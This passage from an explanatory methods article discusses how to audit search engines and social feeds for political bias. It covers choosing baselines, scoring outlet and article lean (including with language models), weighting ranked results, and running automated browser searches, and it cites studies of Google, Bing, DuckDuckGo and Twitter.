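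| Outlets | 2.90 | Outlets in GDELT | 1.68 | 1.72 |
| Appearances | 5.52 | Equal shares | 1.00 | 5.52 |
| Appearances | 5.52 | Articles in GDELT | 2.26 | 2.44 |

Appearances come closest to what users saw. The left-to-right ratio is higher for appearances than for articles because the average left-leaning article appeared about 1.7 times as often as the average right-leaning one.

In his own account, CJR's *Audit suggests Google favors a small number of major outlets* (2019), Diakopoulos wrote that the algorithm was "slightly magnifying" a skew already present in GDELT, and that the study "decidedly cannot say" why some sources dominate. "Slightly" seems fair for the number of articles, but less fair for the number of appearances.

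AllSides' *Audit Finds Evidence of Google's Bias Toward These Media Outlets* (2019) covered the same study but left out the GDELT comparison, which showed that the supply of news also leaned left. It applied AllSides' own ratings to the 20 outlets that appeared most often, noted that only one of them leaned right, and concluded that Google was biased.

The study's main finding was that a few outlets accounted for most appearances. Of 678 outlets, 20 accounted for 52% of all appearances, and CNN, The New York Times and The Washington Post alone accounted for 23%. The top fifth, 136 outlets, accounted for 86%. The Washington Times (2019) misread that last figure and reported that 86% came from "only 20 news sources". For the search "rex tillerson", the secretary of state at the time, 38 outlets appeared, but two of them had 75% of the appearances.

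Concentration and lean are hard to separate here because the three biggest outlets all have left-leaning audiences. A preference for large newsrooms would produce a leftward skew even if the software didn't factor in politics. Diakopoulos suggested that outlets able to produce new articles quickly might have an advantage, since 83.5% of appearances were of articles less than a day old.

GDELT is the weakest part of the comparison. It covers outlets worldwide, and 84% of the articles found there came from outlets with no lean score, compared with 32% in Top Stories. If the unrated articles in both sets split evenly between left and right, the excess would rise from 1.42 to about 1.9. If the unrated GDELT articles leaned left by about 3.5 to one, and the unrated Top Stories articles had the same lean as the rated ones there, the excess would disappear.

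Any supply baseline has a version of this problem, which the political scientist Tim Groeling calls the "unobserved population." Researchers can see what editors ran but rarely what they passed over. Scientific American's *Going beyond Fair and Balanced* describes how he got around this by studying presidential approval polls, which television networks could broadcast or withhold. Few other kinds of news leave such a complete record. Supply is also easy to inflate, because a rewritten agency report counts as much as a months-long investigation. A publisher that doubled its output of cheap articles would raise the share of coverage that the baseline treats as fair for its side.

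### Audience, votes and polls

A demand baseline gives each side a share that matches its readership. It assumes that a search engine or feed should give people what they want, so it favors outlets with large audiences. Epstein used this reasoning to argue that Breitbart deserved more prominence because so many people read it.

Readership is a flawed baseline because it depends partly on the ranking. Damião and colleagues note that a page may appear often because people visit it, or the reverse. Suppose two outlets would have equal readerships if a search engine treated them equally, but it sends 60% of its traffic to one of them. If half of their combined readers come through search, the favoured outlet ends up with 55% of the total, and an auditor using that baseline will measure a skew of 5 points instead of 10. If all readers came through search, the auditor would measure no skew at all.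 Counting only people who go straight to an outlet's site reduces this problem.

Auditors can also use vote shares or polls as the baseline, assuming that attention should follow political support. This baseline favors established parties, and new parties do badly under it if the auditor uses results from the last election.

British broadcasting rules require "due impartiality", where "due" means appropriate to the subject, so a programme need not give every view equal time. During elections, broadcasters must consider each party's past results and current support when deciding how much coverage to give it. *Responsive diversity* (2020), an article on news standards, calls the idea that news should mirror society obsolete. It recommends representing all opinions equally while putting them into perspective for the public.

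In the United States, the two main parties usually get similar numbers of votes, so measuring skew against vote shares gives nearly the same result as measuring it against equal shares. In countries with many parties, the two baselines can differ widely, so Damião and colleagues also compared European search results with past votes, polls and media coverage.

Votes work better as a baseline for mentions of parties than for the lean of outlets, because people vote for parties, not outlets. The political scientist Tim Groseclose nevertheless defined media bias as the distance between an outlet's slant and the centre of American political views. *Remarks on Groseclose's Left Turn*, a critique of his book, objects that this measures disagreement with the audience rather than distortion of the news. It draws a comparison with hiring, where a staff that does not resemble the general population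 is not by itself proof of discrimination. An outlet could count as biased under Groseclose's definition for correctly reporting something most people disbelieved.

### Adjusting for quality

Google says it ranks news partly by how authoritative the source is, so an auditor can test it against that promise. The Economist's *Google rewards reputable reporting, not left-wing politics*, published in June 2019, did this for Google's news tab. Its journalists ran searches for 31 terms for each day of 2018, using a browser with no history in a politically centrist part of Kansas, and collected 175,000 links. They then built a statistical model to predict each outlet's share of the links for each term from:

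- its popularity on social media
- how often it covered the topic
- its accuracy ratings from fact-checking sites
- its Pulitzer prizes
- public trust in it, from a YouGov poll about 37 sources

The test compares the two shares:

excess = actual share − predicted share

If Google favoured the left, left-leaning outlets would tend to get more links than the model predicted, and right-leaning ones fewer. The Economist found no such trend. The New York Times got many links, but about as many as predicted, and Fox News got more than predicted. Most far-right sites got few links because of their poor trust scores, and so did Daily Kos, a far-left site.

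Two search terms stood out. The New York Times was over-represented in searches for "Trump", and Fox News got far more links than expected for "crime". The Economist inferred that Google mainly favours viral stories, since the most inflammatory articles about Trump came from the left and gory crime reports came from the right. This is plausible, but two search terms are weak evidence. These results also show how an average can hide opposite skews on different subjects.

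Under this baseline, better and more widely read journalism deserves more prominence, whichever side produces it. Search companies and established newsrooms tend to favour this standard. The Economist admits the standard's main weakness: "If fact-checkers and Pulitzer voters are partisan, our model will be too."

Suppose two outlets are equally accurate and equally popular, but left-leaning raters score the left-wing one higher. If Google favours that outlet to the same degree, the model will predict its extra links and the audit will find no bias. Estimating the weight on quality from Google's own results can make this worse, because the model may then treat a political preference as a preference for quality. Ratings from politically balanced panels, which Mosleh and colleagues used in their work on Twitter suspensions, would be a useful check. Popularity on social media has a similar drawback,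 since people may share articles they found through Google.

The Economist's result is compatible with the Northwestern one. Trielli and Diakopoulos adjusted only for the number of articles published, while The Economist also adjusted for reach and reputation. Reach and reputation could explain some of the excess in Top Stories, but the audits covered different parts of Google in different years, so comparing them cannot show how much they explain.

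### The average of several search engines

In 2002 Abbe Mowshowitz and Akira Kawaguchi proposed comparing a search engine with its rivals. They pooled the results of several engines for the same queries, treated the pooled distribution as the norm and measured how far each engine departed from it. This method requires no scores for political lean and no theory of what readers should see, but it assumes that the engines' errors differ enough to cancel out.

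Rival search engines are a reasonable standard when each company has its own interest to serve. Edelman and Lockwood's *Measuring Bias in “Organic” Web Search* found that Google's results linked to Google's own services more than three times as often as other engines' results linked to those services. Rivals have no reason to promote Google's services, though they do have an obvious interest in this kind of test.

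The assumption is weaker for politics. Gezici and colleagues object that the norm should be unbiased, but the engines that make it up may not be. If three engines each take 70% of their news from the left, all three match the average and none appears biased.

The average also depends on which engines the auditor includes. Poudel and Weninger (2026), in *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results*, collected news results on 57 contentious topics from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo in autumn 2024. Google returned the most politically neutral sources, and the other two were more likely to return right-leaning ones. Bing and DuckDuckGo resembled each other more than either resembled Google, and DuckDuckGo gets many of its results from Bing. An average of the three would therefore lean right, and Google would appear to lean left when measured against it, although Google was the closest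 to neutral.

### An unranked version of the same feed

To isolate what ranking adds, an auditor can compare a ranked list with the same items before ranking. Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Search Bias*, did this for Twitter's search function. Their input bias is the average lean of all n posts that match a query, which is what users would see on average if the order were random. Their output bias averages the lean of the first post, the first two posts, the first three and so on down to position r, so that high positions count more:

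input bias = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

output bias = (B₁ + B₂ + … + Bᵣ) / r

ranking bias = output bias − input bias

Here s is a post's lean score and Bᵢ is the average score of the top i posts. If four posts match a query, two with s = −1 (left) and two with s = +1 (right), the input bias is their average score, which is zero. If both left-wing posts are ranked first, B₁ to B₄ are −1, −1, −0.33 and 0. The output bias is the average of these four values, −0.58, and all of it comes from the ranking.

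Kulshrestha and colleagues collected tweets for 25 political queries during a week in December 2015 that included a Republican and a Democratic presidential debate. The matching tweets leaned Democratic on average, and Twitter's ranking shifted that lean and sometimes reversed it. For the most popular candidate in each party, the matching tweets leaned towards the opposing side. The ranking weakened this lean for the Democrat and strengthened it for the Republican. Comparing the final results with an even split would have combined the effects of what users wrote and how Twitter ranked it.

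This baseline assumes that the unranked posts are a fair starting point, so it suits a company whose users already lean one way. It cannot detect bias in which posts the company removed beforehand. Pitoura and colleagues add that a platform's design influences what its users post. On social feeds, the usual unranked comparison is the chronological feed, which also leaves out posts from strangers. Outsiders can rarely use this baseline for web search because they cannot see everything in the index that matched a query.

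### Fixing the baseline in advance

An auditor who sees the results before choosing a baseline can pick one that gives the conclusion they want. The Top Stories data alone can yield an excess of between 1.4 and 5.5. Before collecting any results, auditors should write down the baseline, the data behind it and the unit they will count, and post this plan in a public registry that records the date.

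The accusation should determine the main baseline. If the complaint is that Google suppresses conservative publishers, the audit should compare them with publishers of similar output and quality. If the complaint is that readers get only one side, an equal split between the sides is a more relevant baseline, at least on questions without a factual answer. If a company has promised to rank by certain criteria, the auditor can test whether it does.

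The auditor should then report the same results against several other baselines. A skew that points the same way under all of them is much harder to dismiss. If the direction changes with the baseline, the verdict depends on a judgement about fairness, which the auditor should state. In GDELT, 69% of the rated articles came from left-leaning outlets. If 60% of the rated articles in Top Stories had come from such outlets, Top Stories would have leaned left by 10 points against equal shares and right by 9 points against supply.

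## Scoring political lean and combining the scores

To compare search results or posts with a baseline, an auditor has to know which ones lean left and which lean right. Most audits give each source or item a lean score from −1 (left) to +1 (right), then combine a page's scores into one figure. Either step can create or hide a skew, and the choice of formula can determine whether a page appears to lean left or right.

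### Scores based on who shares a site

For their 2018 audit of Google, Robertson and colleagues scored websites by who shared links to them on Twitter. They used a large panel of accounts matched to US voter registration records and calculated

lean score = (r − d) / (r + d)

where r is the fraction of the panel's Republicans who shared the site and d is the fraction of its Democrats who did. If 3% of Republicans and 1% of Democrats share a site, it scores (3 − 1)/(3 + 1), or +0.5. A site that only Republicans share scores +1.

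Using fractions stops the larger party from dominating the score. If the panel had 100,000 Democrats and 50,000 Republicans, then 1,000 Democrats and 1,500 Republicans would have shared that site. Applying the same formula to these counts would give only +0.2.

Dividing 1 + score by 1 − score turns a score back into a ratio. A score of +0.5, for example, means that Republicans were three times as likely as Democrats to share the site. *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) gives scores for several well-known outlets, which can be converted to ratios in this way.

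| Outlet | Lean score | Party likelier to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobin | −0.803 | Democrats, 9.2 times |
| Daily Kos | −0.705 | Democrats, 5.8 times |
| MSNBC | −0.624 | Democrats, 4.3 times |
| The New York Times | −0.260 | Democrats, 1.7 times |
| The Washington Post | −0.234 | Democrats, 1.6 times |
| Fox News | +0.608 | Republicans, 4.1 times |
| Breitbart | +0.742 | Republicans, 6.8 times |

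Steps of the same size on this scale can represent different changes in behaviour. Going from 0 to +0.1 raises the ratio from 1 to 1.2, while going from +0.8 to +0.9 raises it from 9 to 19.

A score of zero means that equal proportions of the two parties shared the site. Robertson and colleagues warn that it does not mean the site is neutral, and they recommend using the scores to compare sites with each other. The location of zero also depends on the method. *Curation Bubbles* (Green, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) averaged the estimated partisanship of whoever made each share, without adjusting for the larger number of Democrats on Twitter. The New York Times scored −0.59 on its scale, but the average for everything in its Twitter data was −0.39. Both scales run from −1 to +1, but an auditor who mixed scores from the two would introduce a skew caused only by the difference in method.

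Some results have no usable score. Robertson's group left out sites with fewer than 50 shares, because a few people could swing the score. A single score for YouTube also wouldn't indicate the lean of a particular video. The Stanford audit of searches for candidates' names excluded social media, campaign websites and encyclopaedias for a similar reason, according to Stanford News (2019).

### Human ratings of outlets

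Other audits rely on people's judgements of an outlet's content. AllSides is the best-known supplier of such ratings, and critics have used them to accuse both Google News and Apple News of bias.

AllSides' main method is the Editorial Review, in which six to nine people examine an outlet. The panel has equal numbers from the left, centre and right, based on a quiz about their own views. According to AllSides, each reviewer first works alone, examining the homepage, politics section, photographs and sometimes archived pages up to six months old. The reviewers then discuss what they found, and may persuade one another, before each rates the outlet from −6 (left) to +6 (right). AllSides averages the ratings within the left, centre and right groups, then averages the three results. The panel can replace this figure if everyone present agrees on another.

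AllSides labels scores between −0.99 and +0.99 as Center, those from 1 to 2.99 in either direction as Lean Left or Lean Right, and anything further out as Left or Right. It deliberately has no scoring rubric. It argues that a formula could average a neutral photo with a heavily slanted headline and rate the article as moderate, when most readers would notice only the headline. This criticism is fair, but without a rubric an outsider cannot repeat the review to check the score. The reviewers also know which outlet they are reading, so its reputation may influence them.

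AllSides tests for this with surveys in which people rate headlines and stories with the branding removed. In AllSides' *Rating the Bias of CBS News, Newsweek, The Daily Wire, MS NOW* (2025), 438 people with a range of political views rated five outlets from 10 pieces of content each. Every group put MS NOW, the former MSNBC, on the left. Respondents on the right rated The Hill Lean Left, while everyone else rated it Center. Its overall average was −1.15, just past the cut-off for Lean Left. Respondents on the right also placed The Daily Wire closer to the centre than others did.

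Such cut-offs can distort an audit that only counts outlets. The Hill at −1.15 and MS NOW at −5.08 each add one to the left's total, although the survey placed MS NOW more than four times as far from the centre. Averaging the scores avoids this, but the result then depends on raters using the scale consistently.

Ratings can also change abruptly. In December 2025 AllSides tried a new survey method, in which six reviewers separately rated 15 headlines and seven full articles from The Bulwark, a site founded by conservative critics of Trump. The Bulwark's rating moved from Lean Right to Left, at −3.57 (AllSides, 2026). The articles that reviewers cited as left-wing all attacked Trump or his policies. Whether this makes a publication left-wing depends on whether "left" means a set of policies or opposition to the current Republican leader. The new rating would switch The Bulwark from right to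 left in an audit of the same search results, so auditors should record the date of the ratings they use.

Auditors should also check how AllSides arrived at each rating, because some come from an "Independent Review" by a single person, which AllSides calls its lowest level of analysis. Columbia Journalism Review's *Bias Busters* (2025) reports that AllSides now earns most of its revenue from services to clients, including Newsweek, the Associated Press and Axel Springer, the owner of Politico. AllSides rates some of these outlets. The article does not report that money has changed a rating, but an auditor who relies on AllSides should disclose this commercial interest.

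Media Bias/Fact Check uses defined scoring levels and weighted calculations, but it describes its ratings as editorial assessments and says that no accepted scientific formula exists. Ad Fontes Media's *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis Methodology* (2021) describes how several trained analysts rated each of nearly 20,000 articles and episodes, which lets the company build an outlet's score from its articles.

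### Differences within an outlet

Any single score for an outlet hides the differences between its articles. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, using about a million political articles that roughly 100 large American outlets published in 2019. Experts rated several thousand of the articles. About 70% of the variation in slant was between articles in the same outlet, and the other 30% was between outlets. The New York Times was clearly to the left of Fox News on average, but at least half of each outlet's articles were neutral or leaned the other way.

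These differences would do little harm if a search engine picked articles from each outlet at random, because the errors would mostly cancel out. They matter when curation favours one kind of article. Suppose an outlet publishes equal numbers of articles scored −0.5 and +0.5, so its own score is zero. A feed that shows only the +0.5 articles has a skew of +0.5, but an audit using outlet scores will measure it as zero.

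Braghieri and colleagues found that the gap in slant between what Republicans and Democrats read on Facebook was 53% larger when they scored articles instead of outlets. Among people who went directly to an outlet's homepage, almost the whole gap came from choosing different outlets. Outlet scores are therefore riskier for social feeds, where users and software pick out single articles.

The risk is greatest for outlets with moderate scores. An outlet scores close to −1 only if Democrats do nearly all the sharing of nearly all its stories, but it can score close to zero either because both parties share the same stories or because each party shares different ones. Green and colleagues give the example of the Wall Street Journal, which scored −0.34 on their Twitter scale. Its 10 stories with the most Republican audiences were mostly conservative opinion pieces, while the 10 with the most Democratic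 audiences were all news reports of events that were good for Democrats or bad for Republicans.

This example also shows that scoring an article's audience differs from scoring its content. A straight report of a Republican scandal will get a left-wing audience score because Democrats have more reason to share it. When outlets with different audiences publish the same agency report word for word, Braghieri's content scores are identical, but audience scores differ. Green's group adds that an outlet's reputation can perpetuate itself. If Republicans avoid The New York Times because they regard it as left-wing, its audience will lean left whatever it prints.

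People also share articles to attack them. On Twitter they did this mainly in quote posts, which add a comment above someone else's post, so Green and colleagues excluded quote posts.

### Labelling single items

Many posts and videos don't come from an outlet, so auditors must label them one at a time, which is hard even for trained people. Braghieri's two expert raters read the title and text of 3,759 articles without knowing the outlet and placed each on a seven-point scale. They considered whether the article used partisan vocabulary, took a position close to one party's, or dwelt on issues important to one party's base. They disagreed about which side an article was on in 6% of cases. In those cases, a research assistant made his own assessment, which replaced the rating he disagreed with.

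The table gives the correlations between methods, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means no linear relationship. The Facebook scores are an older scale based on sharing by users who declared their politics.

| Comparison | Unit | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Robertson's Twitter scores and the Facebook scores | Outlets | 0.96 |
| Braghieri's article scores, averaged, and the Facebook scores | Outlets | 0.87 |
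| Braghieri's model and Ad Fontes Media | Articles | 0.83 |
| Braghieri's model and its experts' average | Articles | 0.76 |
| Braghieri's two experts, after the assistant's changes | Articles | 0.72 |
| Braghieri's two experts, before the changes | Articles | 0.56 |
| Online crowd workers in an earlier study | Articles | 0.23 |

The figure of 0.96 is weaker evidence than the 0.87 because both of its scales measure who shares a site, so they could be wrong about content in the same way. The 0.87 compares content with audience. Agreement is lower for articles than for sites, partly because a site's score averages many articles, which cancels out individual errors. Part of the rise from 0.56 to 0.72 came from the procedure itself, since the assistant replaced ratings in the cases where the experts disagreed most.

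Kulshrestha, Eslami and colleagues (2018), in *Search bias quantification*, scored tweets by the author's politics instead of the text, because 140 characters often gave too little to judge. They built lists of 865 known Democrats and 1,348 known Republicans from labels other users had given them, and inferred each group's interests from the accounts its members followed. They then scored other users by whether their interests looked more Democratic or more Republican. The author's lean matched human labels of the tweet itself at least 70% of the time. Their published scale runs the other way, with +1 for Democrats, which is easy to miss when combining it with other data.

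Language models now make it cheap to label a million items. Braghieri's group trained Google's Gemma 3 model on 3,033 of the expert-rated articles and tested it on 726 others, removing outlet names so that the model could not guess from the source. Training raised its rank correlation with the experts from 0.50 to 0.71. A general-purpose model with good instructions may therefore be much worse than one trained for the task.

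Consistency is not enough either, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. Poudel and Weninger used GPT-4 to sort headlines by how they framed the news, for example as a conflict or a human-interest story. When a headline appeared more than once, GPT-4 gave it the same label 94% of the time. Human coders agreed with each other poorly, at 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 scored 0.69 against the human label, but only on headlines where the humans had agreed, which were probably the easy ones.

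In a political audit, the model's errors must also fall evenly on the two sides. Suppose a feed contains 100 left-wing and 100 right-wing articles. A model correctly labels 90 of the left-wing articles and 70 of the right-wing ones, and labels the rest neutral. Its accuracy is 80%, but an audit using its labels would count 90 left-wing articles and 70 right-wing ones, a skew the feed does not have.

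There is still little evidence on whether language models' scores lean to one side. Among articles that the experts had placed on one side, Braghieri's model put 9% on the opposite side, but that figure combines errors in both directions. Both experts also described themselves as weakly liberal. Braghieri and colleagues are reassured by the model's correlation of 0.83 with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, whose panels include one rater each from the left, centre and right. But the correlation would be the same if the model placed every article half a point too far to the left. There is some reason for concern, since Lerner and Yvon found that language models translated speeches from some European party groups worse than those from others.

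An auditor can test for uneven labelling by having a politically balanced panel label a sample, then calculating the model's error rate separately for each side. The auditor can also run a matched test, like those for hiring discrimination, by changing only the party names in a text and checking whether the score moves to the equivalent point on the other side of the scale.

### Visibility and valence

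Some audits count how often each party or politician appears instead of scoring outlets. This measures visibility but not valence, which is whether the mentions are favourable. One party can be mentioned more often while another is mentioned more favourably, as in this invented set of 100 mentions.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable mentions | 10 | 20 |
| Neutral mentions | 10 | 15 |
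| Hostile mentions | 40 | 5 |
| Visibility (share of all mentions) | 60% | 40% |
| Valence (favourable minus hostile, as a share of the party's mentions) | −50% | +38% |

The system would seem to favour Party A if we only counted mentions, though most of what users read about the party is hostile. Counting is still useful when assessing coverage of small parties, which may suffer more from being left out than from criticism.

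The problem came up in the 2015 study of Twitter search, where tweets about each party's leading candidate came disproportionately from the other side. Kulshrestha and colleagues point out that this hurts a popular candidate if opponents mostly post attacks. When they later compared Twitter with Google, the Google results were much more favourable to candidates, mainly because the top results included the candidates' own websites and social media profiles. The Stanford audit excluded such pages. That makes sense if the accusation is about Google's choice of news sources, but an audit of what voters see when they search for a candidate should include them.

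Hashtags are also misleading as labels. Kulshrestha's group came across #hillarycantdebate, which Hillary Clinton's critics used. Software that matched names to parties would have counted those tweets as Democratic because the hashtag contains her name. When choosing search terms, the researchers dropped this hashtag, along with #debatewithbernie and others that revealed a preference. Even a plain slogan such as #Trump2020 can appear in a post mocking it, so an auditor who sorts users or posts by hashtag should read a sample to see how often this happens.

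Another method scores issues instead of outlets. The auditor uses a survey of what voters consider most important to assign each issue to the party whose voters care about it most. The sharing formula also works here. If 30% of Republican voters and 10% of Democratic voters name immigration as their top concern, immigration scores +0.5. In the United States, Democrats tend to give more priority to the environment, education and civil rights, and Republicans to defence and the economy. A feed full of crime and border stories may help Republicans even if every story is balanced, and outlet scores would not detect this.

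But an issue score doesn't measure what an article argues. An essay in favour of open borders would score +0.5 because it is about immigration. Priorities also change with events and with who is in office, so the survey should be from the same months as the search results.

### From single scores to a whole page

Suppose a search query matches only five results, which are returned with scores of +0.5, 0, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, in that order. Kulshrestha and colleagues call the plain average of these scores, −0.20, the input bias.

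The output bias, the mean of the running averages down the page, gives the top results far more weight.

| Position | Score | Average so far | Weight in the output bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 45.7% |
| 2 | 0 | +0.25 | 25.7% |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 15.7% |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.125 | 9.0% |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.20 | 4.0% |

output bias = (0.5 + 0.25 + 0 − 0.125 − 0.20) / 5 = +0.085

ranking bias = 0.085 − (−0.20) = +0.285

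The page therefore leans left if every result counts equally and right if the top results count more. The weights follow from how often each result enters the calculation. The first result is all of the first average, half of the second, a third of the third and so on, and the last result is only a fifth of the final average. In a list of r results, position i has the weight

wᵢ = (1/r) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/r)

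On a page of 20 tweets, the first has 18% of the weight and the last has 0.25%.

Kulshrestha and colleagues adapted this weighting from a standard measure of search quality, not from records of what users read. If users spread their attention more evenly, giving the five results 30%, 22%, 18%, 16% and 14%, the weighted average would be −0.09 and the page would lean left again. Auditors should therefore try more than one set of weights, especially when the result is close to zero.

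A single page is also weak evidence about the software. These five scores can appear in 20 different orders, so a random shuffle would produce the most right-leaning order, shown above, 5% of the time. Over many random shuffles the ranking bias would average zero, so a nonzero bias that persists across many searches is much better evidence. Kulshrestha's group saved the top 20 tweets for each query every 10 minutes for a week, 28,800 pages in all, and averaged over time. Those pages had room for 576,000 tweets but contained only 34,904 different ones, so successive pages were far from independent tests.

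Each measure answers a different question:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Did the material matching the query already lean one way? | Input bias |
| What does the page contain, for someone who reads all of it? | Plain average of the page |
| What does someone reading from the top mostly see? | Output bias |
| What did the software add? | Ranking bias |

In the example, the page contains everything that matched, so the plain average and the input bias are the same. Usually far more items match than fit on a page, and the ranking bias then combines two effects:

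ranking bias = (page average − input bias) + (output bias − page average)

The first bracket is the effect of selecting items for the page, and the second is the effect of their order. Suppose the same five results came from a large pool with an average of −0.05. The ranking bias would be +0.135, the sum of −0.15 from selection and +0.285 from order. The software would have chosen left-leaning results and put the most right-leaning of them first.

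Outsiders rarely see the pool in web search, so they can usually measure only the effect of order. Robertson and colleagues reported that Google's rankings shifted results to the right after comparing each page's weighted average with its unweighted average. This comparison does not measure whether Google picked a fair set of results to begin with. Even on Twitter, the pool was incomplete, because the stream Kulshrestha's group collected contained only about three-quarters of the tweets that appeared in the search results.

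The ranking bias has a big advantage over the other measures because it does not depend on where zero is. If every score on a scale is 0.25 too low, correcting them changes the input bias in the example from −0.20 to +0.05 and the output bias from +0.085 to +0.335, but the ranking bias stays at +0.285. An auditor who uses sharing scores, where zero only means equal sharing, can therefore be more confident that a ranking moved results to the right than that a page leans right. Errors that affect some scores more than others will still distort the ranking bias, as when a model mislabels right-wing articles more often than left-wing ones.

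Kulshrestha and colleagues drop unscored results and calculate the measures from the rest, so every result below a dropped one moves up in the ranking. If the top result in the example had no score because it was a candidate's own website, the output bias would fall from +0.085 to −0.24. An audit should report what share of results had scores, especially among the top few.

An average also doesn't show how spread out the results are. A page of five centrist articles and a page split evenly between the far left and far right can both average zero, so auditors should publish the spread of scores alongside the mean. When real people supply the searches, heavy users can dominate the total. To prevent this, Robertson and colleagues averaged the results for each participant before comparing groups, so someone who searched 1,000 times counted no more than someone who searched 50.

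## Querying search engines with automated browsers

When bots run the searches, the auditor has to rule out accidental differences between pages and decide what the bots should type.

### Running the searches

The auditor first writes the list of search terms, then sets the location and language. A search engine infers location mainly from the IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Damião and colleagues rented residential proxies, which pass a bot's traffic through a household connection in the chosen place. They set each browser to the local language and translated the queries. For *Search engines in polarized media environment*, Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues (2025) ran bots on Google's cloud service to audit Google and Bing before the 2024 US election. Cloud addresses are easier to use in bulk, but a search engine can detect that they belong to a data centre.

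To see how much location matters, auditors often compare two pages with the Jaccard index:

J = results on both pages / distinct results on either page

If two pages of ten results share seven, they have 13 distinct results, so their Jaccard index is 7/13, or 0.54. Damião and colleagues calculated this index for the websites that Google showed to bots in different places. The websites differed little between US counties, where the index averaged 0.82. Between European countries, it averaged 0.58 when the bots searched in English and 0.11 when each country's bots used the local language, so changing the language replaced most of the results.

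Each search should start in a fresh browser, because an earlier search can affect a later one. In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017, extended from a 2013 paper), Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain. The second search returned the chain's shops in Hawaii as well as Boston. The effect disappeared when the searches were more than 10 minutes apart, so the researchers waited 11 minutes between queries. Makhortykh's group instead closed the browser and deleted its cookies after every query.

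All the bots should send the same query at the same moment. Search engines constantly add new pages, so two results pages collected an hour apart may differ for that reason alone. Hannák's group also sent all its Google traffic to a single IP address, because Google's data centres did not always return the same results.

Some differences remain even then, partly because search companies test changes on random samples of searches. To measure this noise, an auditor runs two identical bots. In a week-long pilot by Hannák and colleagues, two identical browsers got almost the same set of results from Google, with an average J of 0.998, but the order sometimes differed. The rank correlation was 0.88, which means that about three of the 45 possible pairs on a page of ten results were in opposite order. A lean score that gives extra weight to the top results will therefore vary a little between identical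 searches.

The same trick separates noise from personalisation. Hannák and colleagues paid 200 people with Google accounts to run 80 searches each. Whenever a participant searched, two new accounts with almost no history sent the same query. The researchers then calculated

personalisation = P(participant's result differs from a new account's) − P(the two new accounts' results differ)

The difference due to personalisation averaged 11.7 percentage points across all positions on the Google results page, and 15.8 points in a parallel test with 100 Bing users. Without the second new account, the researchers would have counted noise as personalisation.

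They also built accounts that differed in one respect, such as age, sex, browser or browsing history. Only IP address and login status made a measurable difference. This supports using bots without a browsing history, but the searches date from 2012 and 2013, and both companies have changed their software since.

Running extra copies of a bot reduces noise but adds little evidence. Makhortykh's group had 20 bots in each location send every query. If all 20 receive the same page, the auditor has data on only one page. A significance test that treats the 20 results as independent will make a small skew look far more certain than it is.

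### How the search terms change the result

Searching for "abortion Trump" instead of "abortion" returns different articles, possibly from different kinds of outlet. Poudel and Weninger tested this by searching for each of their 57 topics on its own, with "Biden" added and with "Trump" added. Adding "Trump" moved the sources to the left on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, while adding "Biden" made no significant difference.

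Poudel and Weninger suggest that the search engines may be balancing the results of a query they classify as conservative, or that left-leaning outlets write more about Trump because they oppose him. The second explanation is simpler, since it requires only that the software match words. Trump and Biden were also a poor pair to compare, because the searches took place in late September 2024, when Trump was running for president and Biden had withdrawn.

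Poudel and Weninger call the "Trump" searches right-leaning, but they point out that a name in a query doesn't reveal the searcher's politics. Trump's critics search for him too. An auditor who forgets this could report that search engines push conservatives towards left-wing news, when the data show only that articles about Trump often come from left-leaning outlets.

Bruns (2026) reports in *Patterns in Search Results for Queries about the 2024 US Election* that Trump complained during the 2024 campaign that Google's results and suggestions favoured Kamala Harris. During that campaign, Makhortykh and colleagues ran neutral queries such as "elections united states", Democratic queries such as "kamala harris", and Republican queries such as "donald trump". They searched monthly from June to October, then daily from October 23 to November 10, except for three days when their system failed,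 and collected about 306,000 results.

Their model estimated that 61.2% of news sources in the monthly Bing searches leaned left for Democratic queries, compared with 52.5% for Republican ones. Google's ordinary results also leaned further left for Democratic queries than for neutral ones in the monthly searches, but this difference was not significant in the daily searches. Queries with Republican names returned fewer left-leaning sources, whereas in Poudel and Weninger's searches, queries with "Trump" returned more.

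Both groups took their ratings of political lean from Media Bias/Fact Check, so the ratings are unlikely to explain the conflict. Poudel and Weninger searched for news using a name paired with a disputed issue, while Makhortykh's group searched the general web, mostly for a name alone or with the word "elections". Auditors can't predict which way a name will shift the results, so they should report each type of query separately.

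Makhortykh's group also found a skew that did not depend on the query. Roughly half of the news sources leaned left, and between 15% and 35% leaned right. Among the ten most frequent news sources, only Fox News leaned right. The group measured this skew against equal shares for left and right, and did not check how much each side had published.

### Search suggestions

Many people pick a query that the search engine suggests instead of typing a full one, so suggestions can influence what people search for. Haak and Schaer tested whether Google's suggestions for German politicians differed by party, gender or office.

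In February 2022 their script typed the names of 55 leading politicians and recorded up to ten suggestions for each. It also typed each name followed by each letter of the alphabet in turn, making 27 queries and up to 270 suggestions per politician. It then entered each suggestion as a new query and repeated the process to a depth of eight. This collected 21,407 suggestions, many of which a user would see only after several steps.

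Long chains of suggestions drift off the subject. For example, the minister Volker Wissing's name led to "wissing", which is also a place, and then to suggestions about the place. Haak and Schaer removed such off-topic suggestions. They also dropped Gerd Müller, a former minister, because he shares his name with a much more famous footballer.

Software sorted the remaining suggestions into politics, locations and personal matters. Women had slightly more political suggestions than men and fewer about locations. Serving ministers had more political suggestions and fewer personal ones. Each of these effects explained at most about a tenth of the variation.

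The only party effect was that politicians from the CSU, the Bavarian conservative party, had fewer political suggestions. Its p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If the researchers tested seven parties on four outcomes, chance alone would produce one or two results that strong, so this is very weak evidence of political bias. They also classified suggestions by subject, not tone, so "divorce" and "hairdresser" both count as personal.

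### Searches for candidates' names

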